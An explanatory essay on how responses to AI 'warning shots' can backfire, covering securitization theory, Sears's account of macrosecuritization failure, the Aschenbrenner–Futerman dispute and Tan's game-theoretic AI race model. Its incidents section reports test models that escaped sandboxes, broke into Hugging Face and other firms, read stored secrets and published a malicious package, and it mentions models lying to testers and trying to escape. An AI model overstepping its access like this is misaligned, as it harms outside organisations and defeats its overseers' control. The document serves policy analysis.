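# Counterproductive responses to AI warning shots

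## What is an AI warning shot, and when does a response to one make things worse?

An AI warning shot is an event involving artificial intelligence that reveals a serious danger while doing far less harm than the catastrophe it points to. It can be an accident, an attack, a laboratory demonstration, or a company's announcement that its newest model can do something alarming. Some people fear loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop. Others fear misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to do harm. Many in both groups expect a warning shot to frighten governments and companies into safer conduct. But it could also provoke a counterproductive response, which leaves the risk of catastrophe higher than it would have been without it.

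### The hope and the doubt

The hope that a warning shot will prompt governments to act draws on the history of nuclear power. Some forecasters expect a "Chernobyl moment", a limited disaster after which states cooperate on AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build powerful AI, describes this as a common prediction, then disputes it. In *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) report that some security experts thought governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", referring to the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania.

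lc (2022), in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, made the hopeful case at more length. lc was answering pessimists who pointed to COVID-19, which killed millions of people and left governments little keener to prepare for the next pandemic. A virus, lc replied, gives the public nobody to punish, whereas a reactor accident does. Three Mile Island did not conclusively kill anyone, yet anti-nuclear activists won rules so strict that new American plants stopped paying their way. If the public could pin millions of deaths on a large technology company, lc expected something close to a shutdown of AI research. lc did not expect wisdom, and foresaw "a war in the wrong country" alongside the new agencies.

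That forecast depends on how large the disaster is and whether it is clear who or what is to blame. One reader agreed that a large disaster would lead to strong rules, but thought that small disasters, caused by weaker systems, were more likely and would not lead to such rules.

In a comment on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, Rob Bensinger found the title too confident and gave one of the earliest lists of ways a warning shot could backfire. He defined a warning shot as an event in which people perceive AI to have caused a very large amount of destruction, and no incident in 2026 has met that definition. He argued that a good outcome requires people to get many things right at once, while a frightening event changes only how afraid they are. Panicked people make bad decisions about complicated questions. Their first reaction can harden into rules and habits before anyone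 understands the problem, and these can outlast the panic. The strictest rules may well arrive where developers already take the most care, which would let reckless developers gain ground. Machine-learning researchers who resent politicians' sudden attention may turn against safety work altogether. The event may also show people how powerful AI is and draw more money into it.

Another reader objected that a warning shot is specific, useful evidence rather than a random disturbance. Bensinger agreed that it is not random, but thought any large effects might still go in unexpected directions. He concluded that a warning shot could plausibly lengthen or shorten the time before very powerful AI arrives, and that it would save a civilization only if that civilization was already close to coping. He proposed mechanisms but gave no data for them, and each needs to be tested separately.

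*Will there be warning shots?* is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt development of the most capable AI models. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could stop. A disaster that humanity survives would therefore almost have to come from a weaker system, and people could draw lessons from it only about weaker systems.

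Yudkowsky and Soares imagined a terrorist using AI to make a bioweapon. AI companies might respond that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must now hurry to build AI for pandemic defense. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping (a jailbreak), the companies might say that the model wasn't smart enough to notice and that the solution is a smarter one. Yudkowsky and Soares also expected warnings to be unclear. Models had already lied to testers and tried to escape in contrived laboratory settings, and humanity's response was "a collective shrug". Even after a clear warning, they would not be surprised by a reaction that was minimal, unserious or disastrous.

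The bioweapon example shows how easily people could interpret a disaster as misuse. The incidents of 2026 are harder to interpret that way, because in most of them nobody intended to attack a real target.

### The incidents of 2026

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had used it over a few weeks to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave access to a group of large technology and finance companies, and to more than 40 other organizations,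 so that they could repair their software first. The announcement reported no attack, so the warning came only from what the model was able to do.

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On July 16, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. The system reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the system was its own. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with their usual refusals reduced. The models left the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI published a technical report in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw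 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models, mainly the research prototype, ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, among 141,006 test runs, the company found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations during hacking exercises. It found a fourth in August. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an error in the test setup gave them access. In the case that later worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

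On August 5, Meta disclosed a similar break-in by one of its models, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model stopped once it identified the companies as real. All three developers had used the same outside testing firm, Irregular.

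Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. Testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions there.

### From event to outcome

An AI warning shot does not make anyone safer by itself. People have to notice it, interpret it, blame someone for it and adopt a measure in response, and that measure then has effects, wanted or unwanted. The response can go wrong at any of these steps.

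People may not notice a warning shot. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the break-ins. Axios reported that a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on June 27, weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, but staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. Google learned of the Gemini cases in late July and felt that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The public heard about them in September. People can also focus on the wrong events, which is why *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends automated tools to flag incidents that go viral but do little harm. After several false alarms, people may ignore the next warning, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

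People can notice an event and still misread it. In July, Anthropic described the Claude cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the match between a model's behavior and what its makers intend. By September, it had analyzed the same cases more fully and judged the models' conduct misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their targets were real and recklessly continued. It could not find a single root cause. If a regulator had written rules in August based on the July account, those rules would have fixed the test setups without addressing the models' conduct.

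The political interpretation of a warning shot matters as much as the technical one. Officials may take the event as proof that a rival country must not get ahead, and speed up an AI race. They may prepare for misuse when the danger was loss of control. Or they may come to treat AI as a threat to national survival that justifies measures outside normal politics, a process international relations scholars call securitization.

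It can take a long time to establish who or what caused an incident. For five days in July, the public knew about the Hugging Face intrusion but not whose models were behind it. Hugging Face considered both a jailbroken commercial model and an unrestricted "open-weight" model, which anyone can download and run. Either would have pointed to an outside attacker misusing AI, and the public might have drawn that lesson if OpenAI had kept silent. Donald Hobson, another commenter under lc's post, imagined a worse case in which a nuclear warhead goes off in a city and experts disagree over whether an AI, human hackers or an accident was responsible. In his scenario, the evidence points fairly convincingly to an AI a year later, but the disaster is no longer news.

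Even when no one disputes the facts, people can disagree about who is at fault. Rival parties can blame each other's allies, which splits the issue along party lines. The public can also turn against the people who gave the warning or the measures they asked for.

A government may then adopt a measure aimed at the wrong risk, or a cosmetic one that shows concern but would not prevent or limit the harm. It may take emergency powers and keep them. It may also take over AI development, either by nationalizing the developers or by controlling them through contracts and orders.

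A measure that looks sound when a government adopts it can still have bad effects. Jackson Wagner, also commenting on lc's post, expected a warning shot to shut down the most advanced AI projects and others to then start abroad or in secret. This would delay very powerful AI but make it less likely to be safe.

### Weak, late, costly or counterproductive

To call a response counterproductive is to compare two versions of the future. The warning shot has happened in both, but people respond to it in only one. Writing P for probability, the response is counterproductive if

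P(catastrophe | warning, response) > P(catastrophe | warning, no response).

A response to a warning shot makes things worse if it leaves the risk higher than it would have been without the response. Nearly every real policy would fall short of the best response anyone could imagine, so that is not a useful comparison. The world before the event is also the wrong baseline, because a warning shot may itself raise the risk, say by showing criminals what AI can do, and a response that undoes half of that increase has still helped.

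If a government responded to the security-test break-ins only by asking companies to report such cases once a year, that would be a weak response, because it would reduce the risk only slightly. A rule requiring sealed test environments from 2030 onward would be late, because it would do nothing about models developed before then. A six-month outside inspection before every release would delay medicines and reduce income, even if the inspectors caught dangerous models. Banning hacking tests altogether because they had led to break-ins would be counterproductive, since companies would go on building and releasing models without anyone knowing what those models could do.

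Whether a response is weak or counterproductive depends on what would have happened without it. A feeble reporting rule is merely weak if no other measure was likely, but it is worse than doing nothing if it satisfied the public and so stopped a stronger law that was about to pass. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had done nothing, so judgments about real cases have to rest on similar events and on arguments about causal mechanisms. These judgments deserve much less confidence than the inequality suggests.

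Whether a response seems counterproductive also depends on what one fears. People who worry mainly about losing AI's benefits, or about a rival country's lead, will object to strict regulation as counterproductive, while people who worry about loss of control will object to acceleration on the same grounds. Experts drew conflicting lessons from the Hugging Face intrusion within a day of OpenAI's announcement. Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that it was a clear warning shot about models that act against their users' wishes. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted defenders to have unrestricted open models because commercial ones had refused to help analyze the attack. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford thought governments were more likely to restrict open models than to encourage them.

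Some of this disagreement is about values. For example, people differ on whether faster cures are worth a slightly higher risk of catastrophe. Other disagreements are about facts. Someone who thinks a rival's careless AI is the most likely cause of catastrophe can accept the same inequality as someone who fears the race itself, but they disagree about which policy makes the left-hand side smaller.

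Anthropic has drawn both lessons in one year. In April it presented Mythos's abilities as another reason for the United States and its allies to "maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". In September, after its inquiry into the break-ins, it argued for pacing frontier development in a coordinated and verifiable way, so that safety research could keep up.

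## How does an AI danger become a matter of national security?

Anthropic's two lessons from 2026 address different dangers. Keeping the American lead is meant to protect against a rival, and pacing development together against the technology itself. Any government responding to a warning shot also has to decide whom or what to treat as the threat. Securitization theory describes how governments make that decision and what they may then feel entitled to do.

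### From danger to emergency

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, they sorted issues by how governments handle them. Governments ignore nonpolitical issues. They handle political ones under ordinary rules, with debates, budgets and laws. They treat securitized issues as matters of survival and set the ordinary rules aside.

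Securitizing an issue begins when a speaker with authority, such as a minister or a general, declares that something faces an urgent threat to its survival. The thing under threat is called the referent object. It is usually a state, but it can also be an industry, a religious community or the planet's climate. The speaker asks for extraordinary measures, such as war, mass surveillance or the suspension of civil rights, arguing that ordinary procedures cannot deal with the threat. An audience then has to accept both the threat and the measures. That audience may be the whole public or a small circle of political and military leaders. If it refuses, the speaker has made a "securitizing move" but has not securitized the issue.

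The Copenhagen School treats the speaker's declaration as a speech act, the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for words that change the world as well as describing it. A couple marry partly by saying "I do." As Critical Legal Thinking points out, traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, but societies accept traffic deaths as normal. Since 2001, governments have cited terrorism to justify surveillance, war and the suspension of civil rights.

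The theory does not address whether a threat is real. Its founders worried that once the audience agrees, officials could escape legal control and alarm other countries. When one state arms to defend itself, its neighbors may arm too because they cannot tell defense from preparation for an attack. This leaves all of them less safe and is called the security dilemma.

### One incident, two threats

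Suppose an American company is testing a frontier model. The model gets onto the internet, takes over part of a power grid and leaves two million people without electricity. Nobody told it to attack the grid, and engineers need a full day to stop it. Speakers could securitize this loss of control in two ways.

| | The nation in danger | Humanity in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The president's national security adviser | Leading scientists, joined by a head of government |
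| Referent object | The United States | Everyone alive |
| Threat | China, which could build or steal a similar model | Any AI that its operators cannot stop |
| Audience | The president, Congress and American voters | Every government whose country could build such a model |
| Measures that seem reasonable | Secrecy, faster development, military use, export controls | Shared incident reports, limits on training, foreign inspectors |

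The adviser may accept that the model acted on its own. But the blackout showed what such a model could do to an enemy's grid. If China is the threat, publishing how the model escaped would hand China a weapon, and pausing development would let it catch up. The scientists would find secrecy reckless, since a Chinese laboratory that does not know how the model escaped cannot prevent the same failure in its own models. Some measures make sense to both, such as better protection against the theft of models, which would keep them away from China and from criminals.

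The adviser also has a much easier job, because national securitization needs the consent of only one country, while the scientists have to persuade several governments that distrust one another. After a warning shot, the adviser could win for that reason alone, even if the scientists had better evidence.

### Threats and risks in American speech

Speakers in the United States were already using both versions, along with a calmer one, before the incidents of 2026. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examined 25 speech acts from government bodies, technical experts and the press. The researchers labeled passages with 30 codes and counted how often each appeared. The code "security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "militarization" 575, "regulation" 457 and "adversary" 255.

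Researchers have distinguished between describing a threat, which involves naming an enemy and asking for exceptional action at once, and describing a risk, which involves pointing to conditions that could lead to harm later and asking for precautions and safety margins. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly described AI in terms of risk. Of the codes researchers assigned to its text, 20.32% concerned regulation and 1.60% concerned militarization. The figures were 3.34% and 10.67% for a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and that report mentioned China 696 times.

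Scientists and technical organizations mostly described AI as a danger to humanity. In 2023, for instance, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classified that statement as describing a threat to humanity, and statements by an international group of AI scientists as describing a risk to humanity.

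The count for "security" is high partly because the researchers looked for government documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. The differences between documents are more informative. They suggest that an agency's mandate influences which dangers it sees, so it may matter a great deal which agency takes charge after a warning shot. But the study measured what speakers said, not whether anyone accepted it, and people who have just lived through an AI disaster may react differently.

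### Sears on the failure to protect humanity

Buzan and Wæver later used "macrosecuritization" for cases whose referent object is larger than a state. The political scientist Nathan Sears asked why macrosecuritization so often fails when the referent object is humanity. In his 2023 doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto, he studied ten cases, three of them in detail: the attempt to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

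Sears counted a case as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to be heard had warned of a threat to humanity and offered a way to survive it, but states had not done enough to reduce or remove the danger. The failures were international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and AI. He found at least partial success on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter (the global cooling that smoke from a nuclear war could cause).

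Sears attributed the difference to whether the great powers agreed. No world government can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the strongest states decide together whether a danger counts as one. For Sears, those were the United States, China and Russia, the states he judged capable of destroying humanity. Their leaders hear the same danger described both as a reason for humanity to restrain itself and as a reason for the nation to stay stronger than its rivals. Sears named three conditions that affect which view prevails: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have influence and what they want, and what leaders believe about the threat. When these conditions favor the national view, leaders fear the rival state more than the shared danger.

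Atomic energy is the main example. After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, and some wanted a world government. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could lead to a bomb and would inspect the rest. No country could veto its own punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

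The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed, so that countries would ban the bomb and destroy existing ones before controls began. Each side's demand made sense if the other side was the threat. Baruch's order would have made the Soviet Union stop work on a bomb while the United States still had one, while the Soviet order would have made the United States disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The commission approved the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the great powers never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

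*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's account. Its online forum summary, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, describes President Truman as only half persuaded of the need for international control, and Stalin as unlikely ever to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, armies and alliances depended on the bomb, and getting rid of it had become difficult and expensive. Although everyone had seen what the bomb did to two cities, leaders still disagreed about whether it endangered all of humanity and whether it called for extraordinary measures. They might disagree in the same way about an AI, even after clear evidence of its destructive power.

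Other scholars judge the record differently. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find no success on nuclear weapons or climate change. They argue that an international system made of states inclines policymakers to "eternalize" threats to humanity, or treat them as permanent. Belfield (2023), a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, questioned in the tribute *Nathan Sears* whether the Biological Weapons Convention belonged among the successes. The Soviet Union joined the convention, then violated it by building the largest biological weapons program in history. Belfield also suggested that Sears might have counted the limits on missiles designed to shoot down other missiles as a success.

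Many more agreements would count under a lower standard. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability* (2024) lists bans on nuclear tests, bans on nuclear weapons in orbit, in Antarctica and on the seabed, and the American–Soviet arms agreements SALT I and II. The two governments negotiated most of these while each regarded the other as a mortal enemy. Rivals can therefore agree on particular limits without first agreeing that humanity's survival comes before their own. None of these agreements removed the danger of nuclear war, but several probably reduced it, and a partial agreement on AI might similarly reduce the danger from AI.

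### The dispute over *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay on the future of AI. It predicted that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at complex knowledge work, would arrive soon (Kannegieter, *AI Timelines and National Security*, 2024). Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to follow and to give its owner a decisive military advantage. He feared above all that China or another adversary would steal the key model just before that happened. He concluded that the United States had to win the race to superintelligence, eventually through a state-run project. He trusted the American government with such power because the country's checks and balances "have held for over 200 years" (quoted in Dubach, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*).

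Gideon Futerman replied six weeks later, posting as Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*. He used Sears's work to argue that the essay was dangerous as well as mistaken. His argument has five premises:

1. People decide which dangers count as security threats. If a coal plant near the border kills ten people a year in the neighboring country, nobody expects that country to bomb it. If a missile from across the border kills five, an air strike on the launch site becomes a real possibility.
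2. When great powers have treated a danger to humanity as a contest between nations, they have usually failed to contain it and have often made it worse. This is Sears's finding.
3. Aschenbrenner treats superintelligence as such a contest. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the risk that AI itself poses to humanity, while three described a race with China.
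4. Experts can influence which story governments believe, as they did with the ozone hole and nuclear winter. An essay that predicts a race can therefore help start one.
5. Once a government thinks the nation's survival depends on winning, it will no longer seriously consider a moratorium or a joint international project.

Futerman concluded that Aschenbrenner was making the world he described more likely, and more dangerous.

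Aschenbrenner answered the fifth premise by arguing that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down and make its AI safe. Futerman doubted that it would. The United States kept building the atomic bomb after Germany's program had failed, and in the Cold War it feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. A government that has told its citizens that winning matters more than anything else would have to persuade them that the emergency was over before it could use its lead for safety. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, as Aschenbrenner believed, other nuclear powers would also have a reason to attack before it was ready.

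Futerman thought the same fear might also help states cooperate. Superintelligence did not exist yet, so neither side would have to give up a weapon it already had, as the United States would have had to do in 1946. But cooperation works only if each side can detect a secret project by the other.

### How much does the choice of story matter?

Sears's finding rests on only ten cases, and some of them overlap, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern climate change. He also counted AI as a failure while governments were still deciding what to do about it. That leaves too few independent cases to show how often national securitization leads to disaster, although the detailed cases show how it can.

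Futerman wrote that national securitization was "definitionally" dangerous, because it led to macrosecuritization failure, which Sears had defined as an insufficient response to the threat. A reader objected that a definition can't prove a fact about the world. Futerman conceded that he had put it badly and that the definition was slippery, since states might act effectively without ever treating a danger as a threat to humanity. Whether national securitization causes the poor response still needs testing, because bitter rivalry between states may cause both. If it does, AI experts who persuaded politicians to describe AI as a threat to humanity might not change their policies. Sears's first condition, the balance of power, suggests that rivalry is at least part of the cause.

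The same reader also came to think that Aschenbrenner's route was the only one left. He argued that political opposition would block any sensible AI policy unless national security officials supported it, and that Republicans who would not listen to AI safety researchers might listen to those officials. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give this view some support. Getting one government to act is usually easier than negotiating with many, and what one government does for its own safety can protect others. A country that fears AI-designed bioweapons might require its developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which would make everyone safer. If the United States made its companies guard their models against Chinese theft, the models would also be harder for terrorists to steal. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, adds that national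 and existential security often overlap because a nation cannot survive the collapse of civilization.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that what a government sees as the threat, and what it does about it, matter more than whether it wants to protect the nation or humanity. That seems a better guide to AI policy than Sears's contrast alone. A security agency that fears losing control of AI could order useful tests, whereas one that fears China's lead could cancel them to save time. The two researchers accept that a contest between states could lead to militarized AI, less caution and even a strike on a rival's data centers.

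Futerman offered a different answer to the claim that only security officials can act fast enough. Governments prepared and negotiated the Baruch Plan in about a year, and a temporary pause in AI development could give them that much time. Many safety measures also don't require an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of Biden's order requiring developers to report how they train and test their largest models, which resembles ordinary rules for medicines and aircraft. They think a government would probably have to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every model above a certain level of ability. So ordinary politics may be enough for reporting and testing, but probably not for a halt.

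Declaring an emergency on behalf of humanity has its own dangers. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who would get to define humanity and choose the measures that protect it. Powerful states have often used violence in the name of humanity or civilization, while excluding people they regarded as "savages" from both. A few governments and experts could present their own interests as everyone's.

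Hobson and Corry also warn against treating distant risks as if they were immediate threats. A threat has an identifiable source and may pass, but countless things might someday help cause a catastrophe. An authority that tried to guard against all of them could justify permanent surveillance of the whole planet. Hobson and Corry cite a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the most dramatic example of where this reasoning leads. They doubt that the habits of national security, such as secrecy, emergency powers and the search for an enemy, would disappear just because officials renamed what they were protecting.

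They warn about abuse but do not compare its danger with that of an AI race. An agreement between rivals to limit the training of the most powerful models would carry much less risk of tyranny than a world police force, even if supporters justified both in humanity's name.

### Both stories in China

Chinese officials and writers also tell both stories. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after a week of warnings from Silicon Valley that AI could destroy humanity, China dismissed what it saw as "fearmongering". That month Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the AI dangers that worried him. He calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" (translated by Cowhig, 2026). China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports his warning that hostile forces were using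 AI to spread political rumors, and that this directly threatened China's "political, institutional and ideological security". He said foreign spies were also using it to collect secrets. He wanted stronger security reviews and a national platform to monitor AI risks, but also more Chinese research on chips and software. The referent object here is the Chinese state and its political system, and most of the threats he lists come from people using AI, often foreigners.

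On November 16, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay with a much larger referent object, humanity as a whole. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan argued that no country could manage such risks alone. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

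Qing Yuan also accused "certain countries" of turning AI into a security issue for their own ends, imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. The essay calls on states to oppose any country that puts its own security above that of others. It both argues for protecting humanity and complains about a rival, so an American reader could reasonably take it as an offer of cooperation or as an attempt to get the export controls lifted.

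The essay's proposals are mild for a threat to human survival. Qing Yuan wants AI to remain under human control and wants governments to set safety limits that nobody may cross, while leaving industry room to experiment. The essay proposes that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. It does not ask anyone to slow down. In the terms of Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, it describes a threat to humanity's survival without calling for extraordinary measures. As jacquesthibs notes, it may express the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

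Sears would have looked for agreement between the great powers, and a little appeared that same week. On November 20, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. jacquesthibs found that China's official record of the meeting was short and added little detail.

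## Would a warning slow an AI race or speed it up?

David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University in Australia, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (first circulated in December 2025, revised in May 2026) that a warning shot could leave an AI race unchanged or even speed it up. He reasons that if a catastrophe would hit everyone, fear of it gives neither side a reason to let the other go first. This contradicts a common expectation behind talk of joint guardrails, that rivals will hold back once they see how much both could lose. Other researchers have built similar models in which a warning makes restraint possible. Their models differ from Tan's in only a few assumptions.

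### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

Tan imagines two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first to deploy it is the leader and the other is the follower. Deployment costs the leader an amount I. With probability p, the AGI turns out to be unsafe and causes a catastrophe that costs each country D. Otherwise the leader wins a prize worth V and the follower gets nothing. (Tan also allows the follower a share of the prize, but he expects it to be close to zero, because AGI would give its owner military and economic dominance.) The expected payoffs are

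leading: (1 − p)V − pD − I

following: −pD.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, pD, appears in both payoffs because the follower suffers as much as the leader. A country deciding whether to go first cares about the difference between the payoffs, (1 − p)V − I, which does not depend on D, the size of the catastrophe. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Even a country that believes AGI could kill everyone would rather deploy first, as long as the prize multiplied by the chance of getting it safely is greater than I.

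Nuclear deterrence differs from Tan's race because a country that holds its fire survives if its enemy does the same. A more destructive war therefore makes a first strike less attractive. In Tan's race, waiting protects nobody because the rival will deploy anyway.

That leads to what Tan calls the "suicide region", where each country expects to lose by deploying and deploys anyway. Leading beats following once V exceeds I/(1 − p), but deployment is worth its full expected cost, including the catastrophe, only once V exceeds (I + pD)/(1 − p). The region lies between those two values of V. Raising D enlarges it by raising only the upper limit.

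To illustrate with invented numbers, let V = 100, I = 10, p = 0.2 and D = 500. Leading is worth 80 − 100 − 10 = −30 and following is worth −100, so leading is better by 70. Now suppose a warning shot convinces both countries that a catastrophe would be twice as harmful. Leading is then worth −130 and following −200, so leading is still better by 70. The suicide region widens from prizes between 12.5 and 137.5 to prizes between 12.5 and 262.5.

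### When each side thinks its own AI is safer

Tan then lets each country believe that its own AI is safer than its rival's, rather than equally dangerous. If p is 0.2 for a country's own AGI and 0.4 for its rival's, following is worth −200 and leading is better by 170. A warning that doubles D raises this advantage to 270. This speeds up the race because each country now has more to fear from the other's carelessness.

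| | D = 500 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | −30 | −130 |
| Following an equally safe rival | −100 | −200 |
| Advantage of leading | 70 | 70 |
| Following a less safe rival | −200 | −400 |
| Advantage of leading | 170 | 270 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

Tan calls the extra incentive the "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities, or 100 in this example before the warning. With a premium that large, a country would want to deploy first to stop its rival from doing so, even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Both countries can act on the belief that their own AI is safer, although at most one of them can be right.

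Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that his company must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a correction to less trustworthy rivals, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has described American AGI as a defense against authoritarian versions.

Tan's passage on warning shots considers a disaster that makes people raise their estimate of D. But an accident can also change their estimates of p, and then it matters whose AI failed. In the example with unequal safety, if a country's own model escapes from a test and the country raises its estimate of its own p from 0.2 to 0.4, the advantage of leading falls from 170 to 50. If the rival's model escapes instead, and the country raises its estimate of the rival's p from 0.4 to 0.6, the advantage grows from 170 to 270. A warning therefore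 slows the race if it makes each side doubt the safety of its own AI, and speeds it up if each side doubts only the other's.

The break-ins of 2026 involved models from four American developers, so none of the four could easily claim that only its competitors had a problem. An official in Beijing could more easily conclude that American AI is unsafe, and an official in Washington could suspect that Chinese laboratories have had worse accidents and hidden them.

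A warning could also convince both sides that all AGI is more dangerous than they had thought. Each would then have less reason to lead, but only because the prize would seem less likely. In the example with equal safety, p would have to reach 0.9 before a country stopped caring whether it led or followed.

Tan's one piece of historical evidence is that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, just as researchers were giving louder warnings about extinction. That fits his model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies expected large profits and most officials did not believe the warnings.

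Tan thinks a warning shot would help only if it frightened governments into changing the payoffs. They could make a developer deposit money that it would lose if it deployed AGI without a safety certificate, or guarantee the follower part of the prize. With the numbers above, removing the suicide region would require a deposit of 1,000, ten times the value of the prize, or guaranteeing the follower about 48% of the winnings. Tan admits that no company or country could afford the full deposit, though a smaller one would still help. A national regulator could impose such rules on its own companies. But nobody can impose them on both the United States and China without their consent, so they would first have to reach the kind of agreement that the race makes difficult.

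### If nobody deploys

Tan compares leading with following and leaves out a third outcome, in which neither country deploys. Suppose that outcome is worth 0 to each country. In the example with D = 500, deploying first is worth −30, so a country that was certain its rival would hold off would hold off too.

Whether a country gains by breaking an agreement to wait depends on the size of the catastrophe, D. If D were only 300, deploying first would yield 10, and each country would gain by breaking the agreement. At any D above 350, each would lose by breaking it. A warning shot that raised both countries' estimate of D from 300 to 500 would therefore make each want to keep an agreement it had wanted to break.

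Neither country can be certain whether its rival is secretly about to deploy. With D = 500 and equally safe AI, a country should hold off only if it puts the chance of that below 30%. After D doubles, the limit rises to 65%. If each country thinks its rival's AI is twice as dangerous as its own, the limits are 15% before the doubling and 32.5% after. So a warning that speeds up a race between rivals who distrust each other's engineering can also make them more willing to accept an imperfect agreement. Which effect wins depends on whether inspections bring the suspected chance of cheating below the limit.

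Tan argues that if reliable monitoring showed a rival was years from AGI, the leading country could ignore the race and make its system safe. But monitoring could backfire near the end of the race, because a country that learned it was about to lose might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. He would therefore combine inspections with a shared prize.

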